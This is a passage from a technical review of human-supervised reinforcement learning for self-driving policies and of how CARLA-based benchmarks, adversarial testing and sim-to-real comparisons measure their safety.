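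Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. A person can look at the road without following what is happening on it, so cameras that track the supervisor's eyes could catch someone watching a phone but might miss this kind of inattention.

### The people in training studies

Training studies use few supervisors and keep their sessions short. Peng and colleagues used five students for PVP, in sessions of at most an hour. Cai and colleagues also used five students, and *HAIM-DRL* used one experienced driver. In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (C-HAC), the supervised stage in MetaDrive took about an hour. Short sessions are easier on participants, but they can't be used to measure how people supervise in the third or fourth hour. The C-HAC paper also describes training a real vehicle on a university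 campus for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or nearly three hours, but it reports no measure of the operator's fatigue.

*Toward Human-in-the-loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a later account of the Hug-DRL experiments, reports on the largest group of participants, 40 people aged 21 to 34. None had supervised a learning policy before. They controlled only the steering. Turning the wheel by more than five degrees started a takeover, and the program took control back once the steering angle had stayed the same for 0.2 seconds. Someone holding the wheel steady through a long bend could therefore hand back control without meaning to.

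One comparison tested whether supervisors can take breaks. Ten people first supervised only 30 of every 100 training episodes, with the screens switched off for the rest, and later supervised a whole session. They steered for 14.9 percent of all steps with breaks and 25.0 percent without. The policies finished with about the same reward, and the participants reported a lower workload with breaks. This is useful evidence for simulator training, but in a real car somebody would have to supervise during the breaks, or the policy would have to stop driving.

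Wu and colleagues also conclude that their method doesn't need skilled supervisors, but their figures don't support this. The average training reward was −0.21 when the supervisors had practised in the simulator and −0.48 when they hadn't. The researchers report a p-value of 0.11, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 11 percent of the time if practice made no difference. But if the published standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.17 describe the variation among the ten people in each group, an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001. The gap also appeared in episodes without any takeover, so better steering by practised supervisors doesn't fully explain it. Having a driving licence made no significant difference, but that comparison had only five people in each group.

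None of these experiments shows whether people supervise a simulated car as they would a real one. Without physical danger, they might wait to see whether the policy recovers, or take over carelessly because a bad swerve can't hurt them. They also can't feel the car braking or drifting. Yet danger does not guarantee an early takeover. In the rapid approaches that Wang and Zhou reviewed, 40 percent of drivers came within two seconds of a collision after taking over, although their own safety was at stake. These cases were chosen for review, often because they looked dangerous, so they are not typical.

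A direct test would compare when the same people take over from the same policy in a simulator and on a closed track with soft obstacles. The C-HAC researchers used both a simulator and a real vehicle but did not publish such a comparison.

### Using only the timing of a takeover

One way to cope with imperfect supervisors is to ignore how they drive. RLIF, a method that Luo, Dong and colleagues published in 2024, gives a reward of −1 to the policy's last action before a takeover. Reinforcement learning then favours behaviour that doesn't lead to takeovers. Because the policy doesn't copy the supervisor's corrections, it doesn't learn any clumsy driving from them.

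RLIF still depends on when the person takes over. If the policy makes a mistake 1.5 seconds before the person reacts, the penalty arrives 15 steps late. With γ = 0.99, temporal-difference learning can pass about 86 percent of the penalty back to the mistake, but it also penalises everything the policy did in between, including any attempt to recover. A missed takeover brings no penalty. RLIF can therefore tolerate bad driving by the supervisor much better than inattention.

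In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan tested RLIF on three simulated robots, using trained programs of low, medium and high skill in place of human supervisors. On the Hopper robot, RLIF scored an average of 92 points on a normalised scale, close to the 94 of their own method. On HalfCheetah, it scored 16, compared with 87 for their method. The researchers attribute RLIF's poor results on HalfCheetah to inaccurate decisions about when to intervene.

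### Letting a program ask for help

Their own method, AGSA, relieves the person of constant watching. A second program, the gating agent, decides when the policy needs help:

1. The gating agent estimates the long-term value of asking for help and of letting the policy continue, and asks if the first value is higher.
2. The person drives for four steps.
3. The person says whether the request was justified, and whether this correction was better than the previous one.
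4. These answers train the gating agent.
5. The policy's last action before the request receives a reward of −1, and its other actions receive 0.

AGSA relies on the assumption that people judge driving more reliably than they drive, and, as with RLIF, the policy does not copy the person. The robot experiments could not test this assumption because they used simulated judgements, generated from the true reward and from trained value estimates.

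Xue and colleagues also ran AGSA with real people in MetaDrive. The supervisors were college students with little or no experience of the simulator. They used a keyboard, and the program added random delays and sped up the simulation to imitate poor remote control. Sessions lasted no more than 30 minutes, followed by at least three hours of rest. In the table, a safety violation is a collision or a departure from the road. The students rated concentration and stress from 1 to 5.

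| Method | Violations in 20,000 training steps | Unaided success | Concentration needed | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 64 | 17% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| RLIF | 63 | 19% | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| AGSA | 51 | 40% | 1.6 | 2.0 |

PVP's result suggests that imperfect supervision can hurt training. PVP reached 86 percent with a keyboard in its original experiment, compared with 17 percent here. Part of the drop may come from training for half as many steps. Xue and colleagues did not repeat the runs without the added delays, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of those delays.

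AGSA helped in these conditions, but its policy still failed in 60 percent of test drives. It had 5.8 violations per test drive, against 3.9 for RLIF, though a policy that drives further has more chances to commit one. The students were involved in about 7,900 steps. If these came in blocks of four, the gating agent triggered a request for help nearly 2,000 times, or about once in every ten steps.

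The short blocks make the method hard to apply to a real car. At ten steps a second, four steps last 0.4 seconds, so someone who had been looking elsewhere would barely have started to understand the situation before the program took back control. With AGSA, the person takes over on request instead of unprompted, but they still need enough time to respond, and the gating agent can fail to issue a request.

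### Physical models and shared control

*Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* presents PE-RLHF, a method that uses a physics-based traffic model as a fallback. Such a model can be a short formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and how fast the gap is closing. The program compares the person's action with the model's and carries out whichever it estimates to be better. The paper argues that the policy will then perform at least as well as the physical model, even if the human guidance gets worse. Its experiments include human feedback of varying quality.

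That guarantee depends on how accurately the program estimates the values of the two actions. PE-RLHF learns its proxy values from human preferences rather than from a reward function, so poor supervision could also distort the comparison meant to catch it. The fallback guards mainly against bad corrections, and it is less clear how it would help when the person never takes over. A physical formula also needs correct measurements, and a car following one would keep accelerating toward a vehicle that its sensors had missed.

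C-HAC limits how long it needs a person. After a person with a steering wheel has trained the first policy, the program improves a copy of it by reinforcement learning, and the two policies share control. At each step, the program estimates the future reward from each policy's action, with an uncertainty for each estimate. The probability that the new policy's action is better is

P = 1 − Φ((*Q*_g − *Q*_r) / √(σ_g² + σ_r²))

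where *Q*_g and σ_g are the estimate and uncertainty for the human-guided policy, *Q*_r and σ_r are those for the new one, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The new policy drives only if P exceeds 0.85. Suppose its action is worth 12 and the human-guided policy's action is worth 10. If both uncertainties are 1, P is 0.92 and the new policy drives. If both are 1.5, P is 0.83 and the human-guided policy drives.

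When the second stage began, performance fell by about 20 percent with this rule, by 50 percent when the program compared the estimates without their uncertainties, and by 70 percent without any sharing. Performance later recovered, and unaided success rose from 83 percent after the human stage to 91 percent at the end. The mechanism is therefore useful, but its printed guarantee can't be correct, because with the paper's settings, less certain estimates would guarantee that shared control beats the human-guided policy by a larger margin.

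Removing the human supervisor partway through training reduces fatigue, but most of C-HAC's training crashes happened after that point. The human-guided policy is a less capable supervisor than the person it replaces, because it may have learned that person's mistakes and can't recognise dangers it never learned about.

### Automating most interventions

Recent work on robot arms leaves the person even less to do. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a program that repeatedly chooses whether to let the learning policy act, steer the arm back toward a demonstrated path, or run a planned sequence of movements, such as opening the gripper and trying again. The program learns from the outcomes which choice works best. It also reserves periods in which the policy has to act without help, because good assistance could otherwise hide how much the policy has improved. A human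 operator can still override everything.

In five tasks on a real robot arm, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the operator controlled only 0.77 percent of the training steps, against 54 percent with HIL-SERL, which relies on a person for routine corrections. The average success rate was 90 percent, compared with 84 percent for HIL-SERL. Automated and human interventions together still took up 56 percent of the steps, and almost all of them were automated.

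The method would be harder to use in a car. A robot arm can often stop and hold its position while it plans its next move, but a car in moving traffic may have no safe place to stop. The automated help also relies on a successful demonstration and a planned solution for each task, and a car in traffic has no fixed path to return to.

The 0.77 percent measures only how often the operator had control and excludes time spent watching. Lin and colleagues report that the remaining human takeovers came mostly early in training, when the policy had little training and could enter unsafe states. If a car trained this way still needed a human override, the supervisor would watch for more than 99 percent of the time and have to react without warning in the rest.

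## What simulator tests measure

Researchers often test policies without human help on public CARLA benchmarks, which give each policy a driving score. That score depends on the policy's driving, but also on the scoring formula, route length, how much of the test the policy saw in training, and sometimes test software that steers for the policy.

### A test drive in CARLA

Most CARLA benchmarks adapt the rules of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. A test drive runs as follows:

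1. The program places the car at the start of a route and gives the policy a list of points to pass, each with an instruction such as a left turn. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the points can be hundreds of metres apart.
2. The policy sets off through simulated traffic.
3. When the car reaches a set place, a script starts a hazard. A pedestrian might step out from behind a parked van, or the car ahead might brake hard.
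4. The drive ends at the destination. It ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from the route, does nothing for 180 simulated seconds or runs out of time.
5. The program counts the infractions and calculates the score.

### The driving score

The driving score for a route is

*D* = *R* × *P*, with *P* = 1 / (1 + Σ *c*ⱼ*n*ⱼ)

Here *R* is the percentage of the route completed, *n*ⱼ is the number of infractions of type *j*, and *c*ⱼ is the weight of that type. The benchmark score is the average over all routes. Until March 2025, the Leaderboard instead multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction, as set out in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*.

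| Infraction | Current weight (2.1) | Older factor (2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Staying stuck in a scenario for four minutes | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Driving much more slowly than nearby traffic also costs points, and any distance driven off the road doesn't count as progress.

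A car that completes its route but hits another vehicle and runs a red light scores 47.6, because the current penalty multiplies its score by 1/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476. If the car had stopped for good after 60 percent of the route, with the same infractions, it would have scored 28.6. Under the older rules, the completed route would have scored 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

CARLA changed its scoring formula because teams had learned to raise their scores by ending a drive early. For example, a policy that hits a vehicle after every fifth of a route would score 24 under the older rules if it stopped just before its second collision, but only 13 if it finished the route with four collisions. Under the current rules, the same two drives score 23.5 and 26.3, so finishing gives the higher score. Stopping early can still raise the score if the policy is certain to mishandle a hazard just ahead. A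 clean drive that stops at 90 percent of the route scores 90, before any penalty for slowness, while a drive that finishes after hitting a pedestrian scores 50.

Many published benchmark results still use the older kind of penalty, including those in *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a policy called TransFuser v6 (TFv6). CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions.

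### Collisions behind a high average

Under the older rules, a policy that completes all 100 routes but hits another vehicle on 20 of them has an average score of 92. A policy that drives 92 routes perfectly and never starts moving on the other eight gets the same score, though the first would be far more dangerous on a street. The penalty also depends on what the car hits, not how hard, so scraping a vehicle while parking lowers the score as much as hitting one at high speed.

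Success rates are stricter, because a single infraction makes the whole route a failure. TFv6 scored 95.2 on Bench2Drive, with a success rate of 86.8 percent. If its successful routes scored 100 each, its failed routes must have averaged about 64, close to the score of 60 for a completed route with one vehicle collision. Nguyen and colleagues instead attribute the gap to infractions near the end of short routes, which they argue lower the score only slightly. That is true of errors that end the drive, such as leaving the route, but a collision lowers the score by the same fraction wherever it happens.

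The failures are more informative than either number. Zhong and colleagues recorded 73 failed Bench2Drive routes for SimLingo, the policy from which they developed RoG-DAgger. They set aside five that involved an emergency vehicle approaching from behind, which SimLingo's front camera cannot see. Of the other 68 failures, 53 involved a collision. SimLingo's success rate suggests that the 73 failures came from one pass over the 220 routes. If so, SimLingo had a collision on roughly one route in four, despite a driving score of about 85.

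### Short routes, long routes and unfamiliar hazards

*Bench2Drive* (2024) introduced short test routes partly because scores on long ones varied so much by chance. Its 220 routes average about 150 metres, or 33 kilometres in total, and each contains one hazard. They cover 44 types of scenario, with about five routes for each. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive leaves the penalty for slow driving out of the driving score and reports speed relative to traffic separately. A policy can therefore drive very slowly past hazards without losing points for it, as long as it finishes in time.

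Short routes with one hazard each make it easier to see what a policy cannot do, if researchers report results by scenario. In *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026), a planner called PLUTO scored 100 on routes with a parked obstacle and 13.4 on routes with a construction obstacle, while another planner scored 84.0 and 65.9. A developer choosing between them would learn little from an overall average.

Longest6 v2 tests endurance. According to *CLEAR* (2026), it has 36 routes of one to two kilometres in six towns, with fast traffic and 5 to 21 hazards per route, drawn from seven types. It also penalises driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

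*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests policies in unfamiliar situations with 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road, traffic and destination. One is an ordinary CARLA route, and the other contains something that standard CARLA does not, such as an animal crossing, a car parked at an odd angle or a road blocked by hay bales. The pairs cover 17 new kinds of scenario, and policies may not train on any of them. A version of the privileged expert PDM-Lite, extended for these scenarios, succeeds on 95 percent of the altered routes, so nearly all of them are solvable.

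The table compares policies that drive from sensors on all three benchmarks. TransFuser++ is the predecessor of TFv6.

| Policy | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success | Longest6 v2 score | Fail2Drive success, ordinary | Fail2Drive success, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 67.3% | 23 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.3% | 22 | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 69.1% | 7 | 70.7% | 56.7% |
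| RoG-DAgger | 90.1 | 73.3% | 45 | 80.3% | 63.0% |
| TFv6 | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 | – | – |

HiP-AD beats SimLingo on Bench2Drive but gets only a third of SimLingo's score on Longest6 v2. Nguyen and colleagues point out that HiP-AD's training data were optimised for Bench2Drive. A developer who tested only on Bench2Drive would have picked HiP-AD, even though it performs much worse on long drives.

Penalties multiply along a route, so a policy can score lower on Longest6 v2 than on Bench2Drive without handling each hazard worse. A policy that keeps an average of 94 percent of its score at each hazard keeps about 45 percent after 13 hazards, the midpoint of the range, while one that keeps 89 percent at each hazard ends with 22 percent. RoG-DAgger could therefore double SimLingo's score by losing about 6 percent per hazard instead of 11. On Bench2Drive, which has one hazard per route, RoG-DAgger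 loses 10 percent and SimLingo loses 15. This calculation ignores unfinished routes, but it suggests that the improvement per hazard is similar on both benchmarks and that longer routes magnify its effect on the score.

Scores have risen quickly. *ROSE-Drive* (November 2026) runs a layer of software on top of an existing policy to select driving tasks from current observations. With a policy called AutoMoT, it scored 97.7 on Bench2Drive, slightly more than PDM-Lite's 97.0, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the best systems. With another policy, *ROSE-Drive* scored 90.3 on Fail2Drive, but only after its developers had extended it to handle that benchmark's unusual conditions. This shows that software can handle these conditions when it has been prepared for them. Fail2Drive was designed to test systems without such preparation, which is how SimLingo and RoG-DAgger were tested.

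### Familiar hazards

CARLA's standard scenarios reuse a small set of objects and behaviours, and many policies train on the same kinds of scenario they are tested on. A policy can then do well by recognising the scenario without identifying the danger. Fail2Drive found that changing the scenario lowered the success rate of seven learned policies by an average of 22.8 percent relative to the ordinary routes.

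Some of the failures show what the policies had learned. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects, so it doesn't have to recognise them in images. On construction sites it scored 100 on a scale that combines driving score and success rate. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign in the road, its score fell to 0 because it had learned to go round cones. TransFuser++ relied on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 when the sign was missing. None of the four strongest policies stopped for a wall across the road, although TransFuser++ has lidar, which can detect a wall whatever is printed on it.

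Policies coped much better when they only had to slow down for something unusual. The combined score of the four strongest policies fell by an average of 7.2 percent for animals, altered stop signs and cars without working brake lights, but by 53.6 percent for situations that required new behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road. The second figure somewhat overstates the effect of unfamiliarity, because the blocked road is compared with the same road without a hazard, and part of the drop comes from the difficulty of having to stop.

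RoG-DAgger improved most on these new behaviours, with a combined score of 62.0 compared with SimLingo's 31.2. It sometimes stopped at blocked roads that SimLingo drove straight into, although its training included no fully blocked road. But it scored lower than SimLingo, 80.7 to 86.8, on routes where it should have ignored something harmless, such as roadworks beside the road. Training on near-collisions may have made it too quick to react.

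### Familiar towns

A policy can also score higher because it was trained on the town where it is tested. Nguyen and colleagues trained one version of TFv6 without data from Town13, a large CARLA map, and another with it. They tested both on 20 Town13 routes, which averaged 12.4 kilometres and had roughly 100 hazards each. On a score that adjusts the penalties for distance, the version without Town13 data reached 4.04 and the version with it reached 14.65. The extra data may also have helped in other ways, but a result from a training town is a poor guide to driving elsewhere. Bench2Drive and Longest6 v2 both test in towns included in these policies' training data.

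The same experiment shows why the adjustment was necessary. TransFuser++ completed an average of 50 percent of each route without Town13 in its training data and 69 percent with it. Its ordinary driving score nevertheless fell from 1.08 to 0.96, because it drove farther and incurred more penalties, while its adjusted score rose from 2.12 to 4.94.

### Simplified observations and scripted road users

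Takeover experiments that give the policy a list of numbers or an overhead map do not reveal perception errors. When policies use sensor data, their scores also depend on which sensors they have. A smaller version of TFv6 scored 43 on Longest6 v2 with cameras alone and 54 with cameras, lidar and radar.

Perfect information also helps experts, but it is unclear how much. RoG-DAgger's expert, which had a restricted view, scored 55 on Longest6 v2, while PDM-Lite scored 73. Nguyen and colleagues similarly restricted their own expert's view but also made it brake more cautiously, and it scored 73 too. More cautious driving can apparently make up for a restricted view, at least in CARLA.

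The other road users follow scripts, and policies learn those scripts as well. In standard CARLA, only emergency vehicles take the test car's right of way at junctions. When Gerstenecker and colleagues had ordinary cars do this instead, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often. When pedestrians walked along the lane ahead, SimLingo hit them in 87 percent of cases. Its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, as if the policy were matching the scene to one from its training.

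Recorded traffic replaces these scripts with real human behavior, but it cannot react to the policy. In NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, the other road users repeat their recorded movements, as they do in TakeVLA's reconstructed scenes. If people drove the surrounding cars live, the traffic would be both realistic and reactive. None of Bench2Drive, Longest6 v2 or Fail2Drive does this, so their scores don't show how a policy would negotiate a merge with an impatient driver. Such a test would be slow, though, and it would be hard to compare policies fairly because no two drives would be the same.

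### Test software that steers

*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the policy's steering. The controller calculates one steering angle from the policy's planned path and another that points straight at the next navigation point, and it uses the second whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off course. In some scenarios, this overrode the policy in more than half of all time steps. The override can correct a drift that the policy would have made worse, or cancel a swerve needed to avoid an obstacle.

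The researchers switched the override off and tested two widely cited policies on Dev10, a subset of ten Bench2Drive routes. UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, and its success rate fell from 30 percent to zero. VAD's score stayed at 52. Of the eight systems they examined, only these two use the default controller, so the fault doesn't explain the scores of SimLingo or TFv6. But the test shows that two policies with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in how much of the driving they do.

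Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also tested a car that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 18 kilometres an hour and steered toward the navigation points. It scored 49 on Dev10 and succeeded on two of the ten routes. Before its takeover training, *CoReVLA*'s model did barely better than this car on the same routes.

Bench2Drive's comfort score was more flawed because it rewarded cars for standing still. It divides a drive into one-second pieces and counts those with smooth motion, so a stuck car keeps earning points. Across the eight systems, the score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. In a corrected version that counts distance instead of time, the correlation was 0.06.

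### Variation between runs

A policy's score can change between runs of the same test because small timing differences change how the traffic unfolds. According to LEAD's *FAQ*, scores typically vary by 1 to 2 points on Bench2Drive and by 5 to 7 on Longest6 v2. This variation could explain a one-point difference on Bench2Drive, but it is far too small to explain RoG-DAgger's 23-point lead over SimLingo on Longest6 v2.

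Retraining adds more variation, since two policies trained in the same way from different random starting values can drive differently. Jaeger, Chitta and colleagues (2024), in *Common Mistakes in Benchmarking Autonomous Driving*, recommend at least three runs. On one benchmark, they had to train three policies separately and test each three times before chance stopped dominating the results. They also complain that papers based on a single run have become common again. Most of the human takeover results from MetaDrive also come from a single run, including HACO's low scores in the PVP experiment.

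Independent tests of finished policies match published results more closely. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues downloaded the published versions and reran them on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. TFv6 scored 94.5, within a point of its published result. SimLingo scored 87.7, compared with a published 85.1, and its success rate was 71.2 percent, compared with 67.3. The shift in SimLingo's results is more than half as large as RoG-DAgger's improvement over SimLingo.

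Repeated runs reduce the noise from chance events on a given set of routes, but they don't show how the policy would do on other routes. If the 220 routes were a random sample from a larger collection, a success rate of 73 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about six points either way. Fail2Drive has only 100 altered routes, so the margin there would be about ten points. RoG-DAgger's eight-point lead over SimLingo on those routes may well be real, since both policies faced the same scenarios and their scores were averaged over several runs. To check, researchers would have to compare the two policies route by route.

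### What a perfect result would prove

Suppose a future policy completes all 220 Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. Its true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each route independently has a probability *p* of failure, the probability of no failures is (1 − *p*)²²⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/220) ≈ 0.0135

A policy with a failure rate above about 1.4 percent would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing every test route without a failure, so 1.4 percent is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. With 150-metre routes, that is about one failure every 11 kilometres. When no route fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of routes, so lowering it to one failure in 10,000 routes would take about 30,000 routes without a failure.

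Even the 1.4 percent limit is too optimistic, because the routes are not independent. About five routes share each scenario type, and a policy that cannot handle construction sites will probably fail on most of the routes that have one. In the extreme case, all routes of a type succeed or fail together, so the test contains only 44 independent results and the limit rises to 6.6 percent. Running the same 220 routes three times does not lower the limit to 0.45 percent, because the repeats change the timing but add no new situations.

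The limit on the failure rate also applies only to routes drawn from the same distribution as the test routes. Passing every Bench2Drive route would place no limit on failures at a road blocked by hay bales. Bench2Drive's routes are public, and developers often choose between versions of a policy by testing them there, so the version they choose is partly fitted to the test. Every route contains a hazard, unlike most 150-metre stretches of real road, so converting the failure rate into crashes per kilometre of ordinary driving requires knowing how often each hazard occurs.

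### Searching for failures

Adversarial scenario search, in which a program deliberately looks for a policy's weaknesses, finds them more efficiently than a fixed list of routes. If a car cuts in front of the policy, for example, the program can vary the gap the car leaves, its speed and how hard it brakes afterward. The program runs a first set of combinations, records how close each came to a collision, and then tries new combinations near the most dangerous ones. After a few hundred runs, it may find a crash that random testing would take months to produce.

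*KING*, which Niklas Hanselmann and colleagues published in 2022, applies this idea to whole paths. It uses a simple model of vehicle motion to calculate how a small change in another car's path would affect the distance between that car and the policy's car, then bends the path toward a collision. Where the collision can be avoided, a privileged expert shows how. Training on these solutions reduced a policy's collisions in CARLA, both in new scenarios generated the same way and in handwritten ones.

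The expert also helps researchers judge whether a crash should count against the policy. A program with unlimited control over the other cars can always cause a crash by ramming the policy's car from the side, so a crash counts only if the other car behaved plausibly and a competent driver could have escaped. Fail2Drive's toolbox includes an expert so that researchers can check whether a new scenario has a solution, though a better driver may still solve a scenario that the expert fails.

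One valid crash proves that the policy can fail in that way, and developers can then reproduce the crash, correct the policy and test it again. If 60 of 200 runs in a search end in a collision, the 30 percent rate measures how well the search finds collisions, not how often they would happen on real roads. The combination of gap, speed and braking that causes the collision might occur in one real cut-in out of a thousand or one in a billion. A search that finds no collisions is also weak evidence of safety, because it may have covered the wrong situations or varied the wrong things. For example, a search over cut-ins would not have uncovered PlanT 2.0's dependence on traffic cones.

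### Estimating how often failures happen

Estimating a failure rate requires a model of how often each situation occurs. The simplest method is to draw situations from that model at random, but this takes many simulations when failures are rare. Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 is dangerously tight, and the policy crashes in 20 percent of those and in no others. The crash rate is then 2 in 100,000 cut-ins. An estimate accurate to about 10 percent requires around 100 crashes, which would take about five million simulated cut-ins.

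Importance sampling simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and corrects for this afterward. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of situation *x* in normal traffic and *g*(*x*) its probability in the test, the estimate from *n* runs is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *F*(*x*ᵢ) · *f*(*x*ᵢ) / *g*(*x*ᵢ)

where *F*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. Let half of the test runs be tight cut-ins. Each crash in one of them then counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. In 1,000 runs, about 500 are tight and 100 end in a crash, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. The accuracy is about the same as before, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

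Shuo Feng and colleagues built a full test environment on this principle in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023). Their simulated traffic follows patterns from real driving most of the time, and a learned program makes other vehicles act dangerously only when a crash is possible. After correcting for these interventions, they estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic.

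The reduction in runs depends on knowing in advance where the failures are. In the cut-in example, the test also included about 500 ordinary cut-ins, none of which ended in a crash. By themselves, those runs show only with 95 percent confidence that the crash rate in ordinary cut-ins is below about 0.6 percent, which is 300 times the estimated total crash rate. The estimate is precise only if other evidence supports the assumption that the policy handles ordinary cut-ins safely. A single crash in those 500 runs would count as two full crashes and raise the estimate a hundredfold.

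Errors in the traffic model directly affect the estimated crash rate. If the model assumes that tight cut-ins happen once in 10,000 times but they happen once in 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the mistake. Situations that the model leaves out contribute nothing to the estimate, however dangerous they are. Adversarial search can expose some of those omissions, but measuring how often the situations occur requires data from real traffic.

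## From the simulator to a real vehicle

A policy trained in CARLA has learned only from CARLA's images, cars and traffic. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between its performance in the simulator and in a real vehicle. The gap has several causes, and a method that addresses one may not address the others.

### Where the gap comes from

Simulated images differ from real ones in texture, lighting and noise. A policy that has learned to brake for clean, evenly lit vehicles might not react to a dirty white van against a low sun. Matthew Johnson-Roberson and colleagues measured part of this effect in *Driving in the Matrix* (2017). They trained the same car detector separately on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and on real street photographs, then tested each version on other real photographs. The detector trained on 10,000 game images was less accurate than the one trained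 on about 3,000 real photographs. With 50,000 game images it became more accurate than the version trained on real photographs, but increasing the number to 200,000 improved it little further. In car detection, more images can therefore make up for less realistic ones. Driving also requires judging distances and speeds, which this test did not cover.

A real car also responds to commands differently from a simulated one. *Data-Driven Steering Dynamics Modeling and Steering Angle Tracking Control for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2026) recorded the steering of a 2025 Nissan Leaf 100 times a second and built a simulator from the recordings. A conventional steering controller tuned in this simulator needed retuning on the car. A neural-network controller that had not overshot the commanded angle in simulation did so on the car, by an amount that depended on the direction of the turn. The simulator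 did not reproduce this behaviour even though it was fitted to that particular car, so a generic car model would probably leave out more.

Delay can turn good steering into weaving. Suppose a policy steers so that the car returns to the lane's centre at a sideways speed proportional to its distance from it:

*y*′(*t*) = −*k* · *y*(*t* − τ)

Here *y* is the distance from the centre, τ is the delay between seeing and responding, and *k* sets how strongly the policy corrects. With *k* = 2 per second, a car half a metre off centre moves back at 1 metre per second. It returns smoothly if *k*τ is below 1/e, which here means a delay under 0.18 seconds. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car overshoots the centre and weaves before it settles. If *k*τ exceeds π/2, which here means a delay over about 0.79 seconds, each swing is wider than the last. Neither the weaving nor the widening swings would appear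 in a simulator that applies every action instantly.

Simulated traffic that replays a recorded drive doesn't react to the policy, which can add dangers or hide them. If the policy pulls out in front of a van, the van carries on and hits it, where a real driver might have braked. If the policy slows down to let a cyclist cross, a cyclist who waited in the recording still waits, where a real one might set off. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some measurements of how much the choice of traffic matters. It reconstructs recorded drives as simulated scenes and trains an existing policy further in them. The original policy succeeded in 73.7 percent of rare, dangerous test scenes, with a progress score of 46.7. After training on replays of altered rare scenes, it succeeded in 87.2 percent, but its progress score fell to 32.5, apparently because it had learned to avoid trouble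 by hanging back. Training in scenes that responded to the policy gave a success rate of 78.0 percent and a progress score of 56.7. Adding a learned model of other drivers gave 88.9 percent and 47.7. These tests also took place in simulation, so they don't show which kind of simulated traffic is closest to real traffic.

The mix of situations matters even when each one is realistic. In the same project, further training on ordinary recorded drives raised the policy's score on ordinary scenes from 85.6 to 87.7 but lowered its success rate in rare scenes from 73.7 to 69.6 percent. A developer who tested only on ordinary scenes would have released the policy that handled rare ones worse.

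### Measuring agreement

Researchers can measure the gap between the simulator and a real vehicle directly by staging a situation on a closed track, rebuilding it in the simulator with the same positions, speeds and timing, and running the same policy in both. They can then compare the car's path, its closest distance to other road users and whether it crashed. Each version needs several runs because results can vary even when the setup is identical. If the real car's stopping point varies over a two-metre range, a simulated stop one metre from the average does not indicate a fault in the simulator.

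A different approach calculates the correlation between several policies' simulated and real scores. Abhishek Kadian and colleagues did this with an indoor robot in *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020). The correlation for success rates was only 0.18 at first, largely because policies had learned to slide along walls in the simulator, which the real robot could not do. After the researchers changed the simulator's settings, the correlation rose to 0.84.

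A high correlation between simulated and real scores helps with choosing between policies but not with estimating how safe they are. If three policies score 90, 80 and 70 in simulation and 60, 50 and 40 in reality, the correlation is 1, although every simulated score is 30 points too high.

Nor do equal averages mean that the same failures occur. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 100 situations in the simulator and in 10 of the same 100 on the track. Both success rates are 90 percent. If the failures are unrelated, only one situation on average appears in both groups, and a developer who corrects all ten simulated failures leaves nine real ones in place. The simulated and real outcomes would still agree in 82 of the 100 situations, because most situations are easy in both. Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

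κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. In this case both are 0.82, so κ is 0. If six of the ten failures coincide, the outcomes agree in 92 situations and κ is 0.56.

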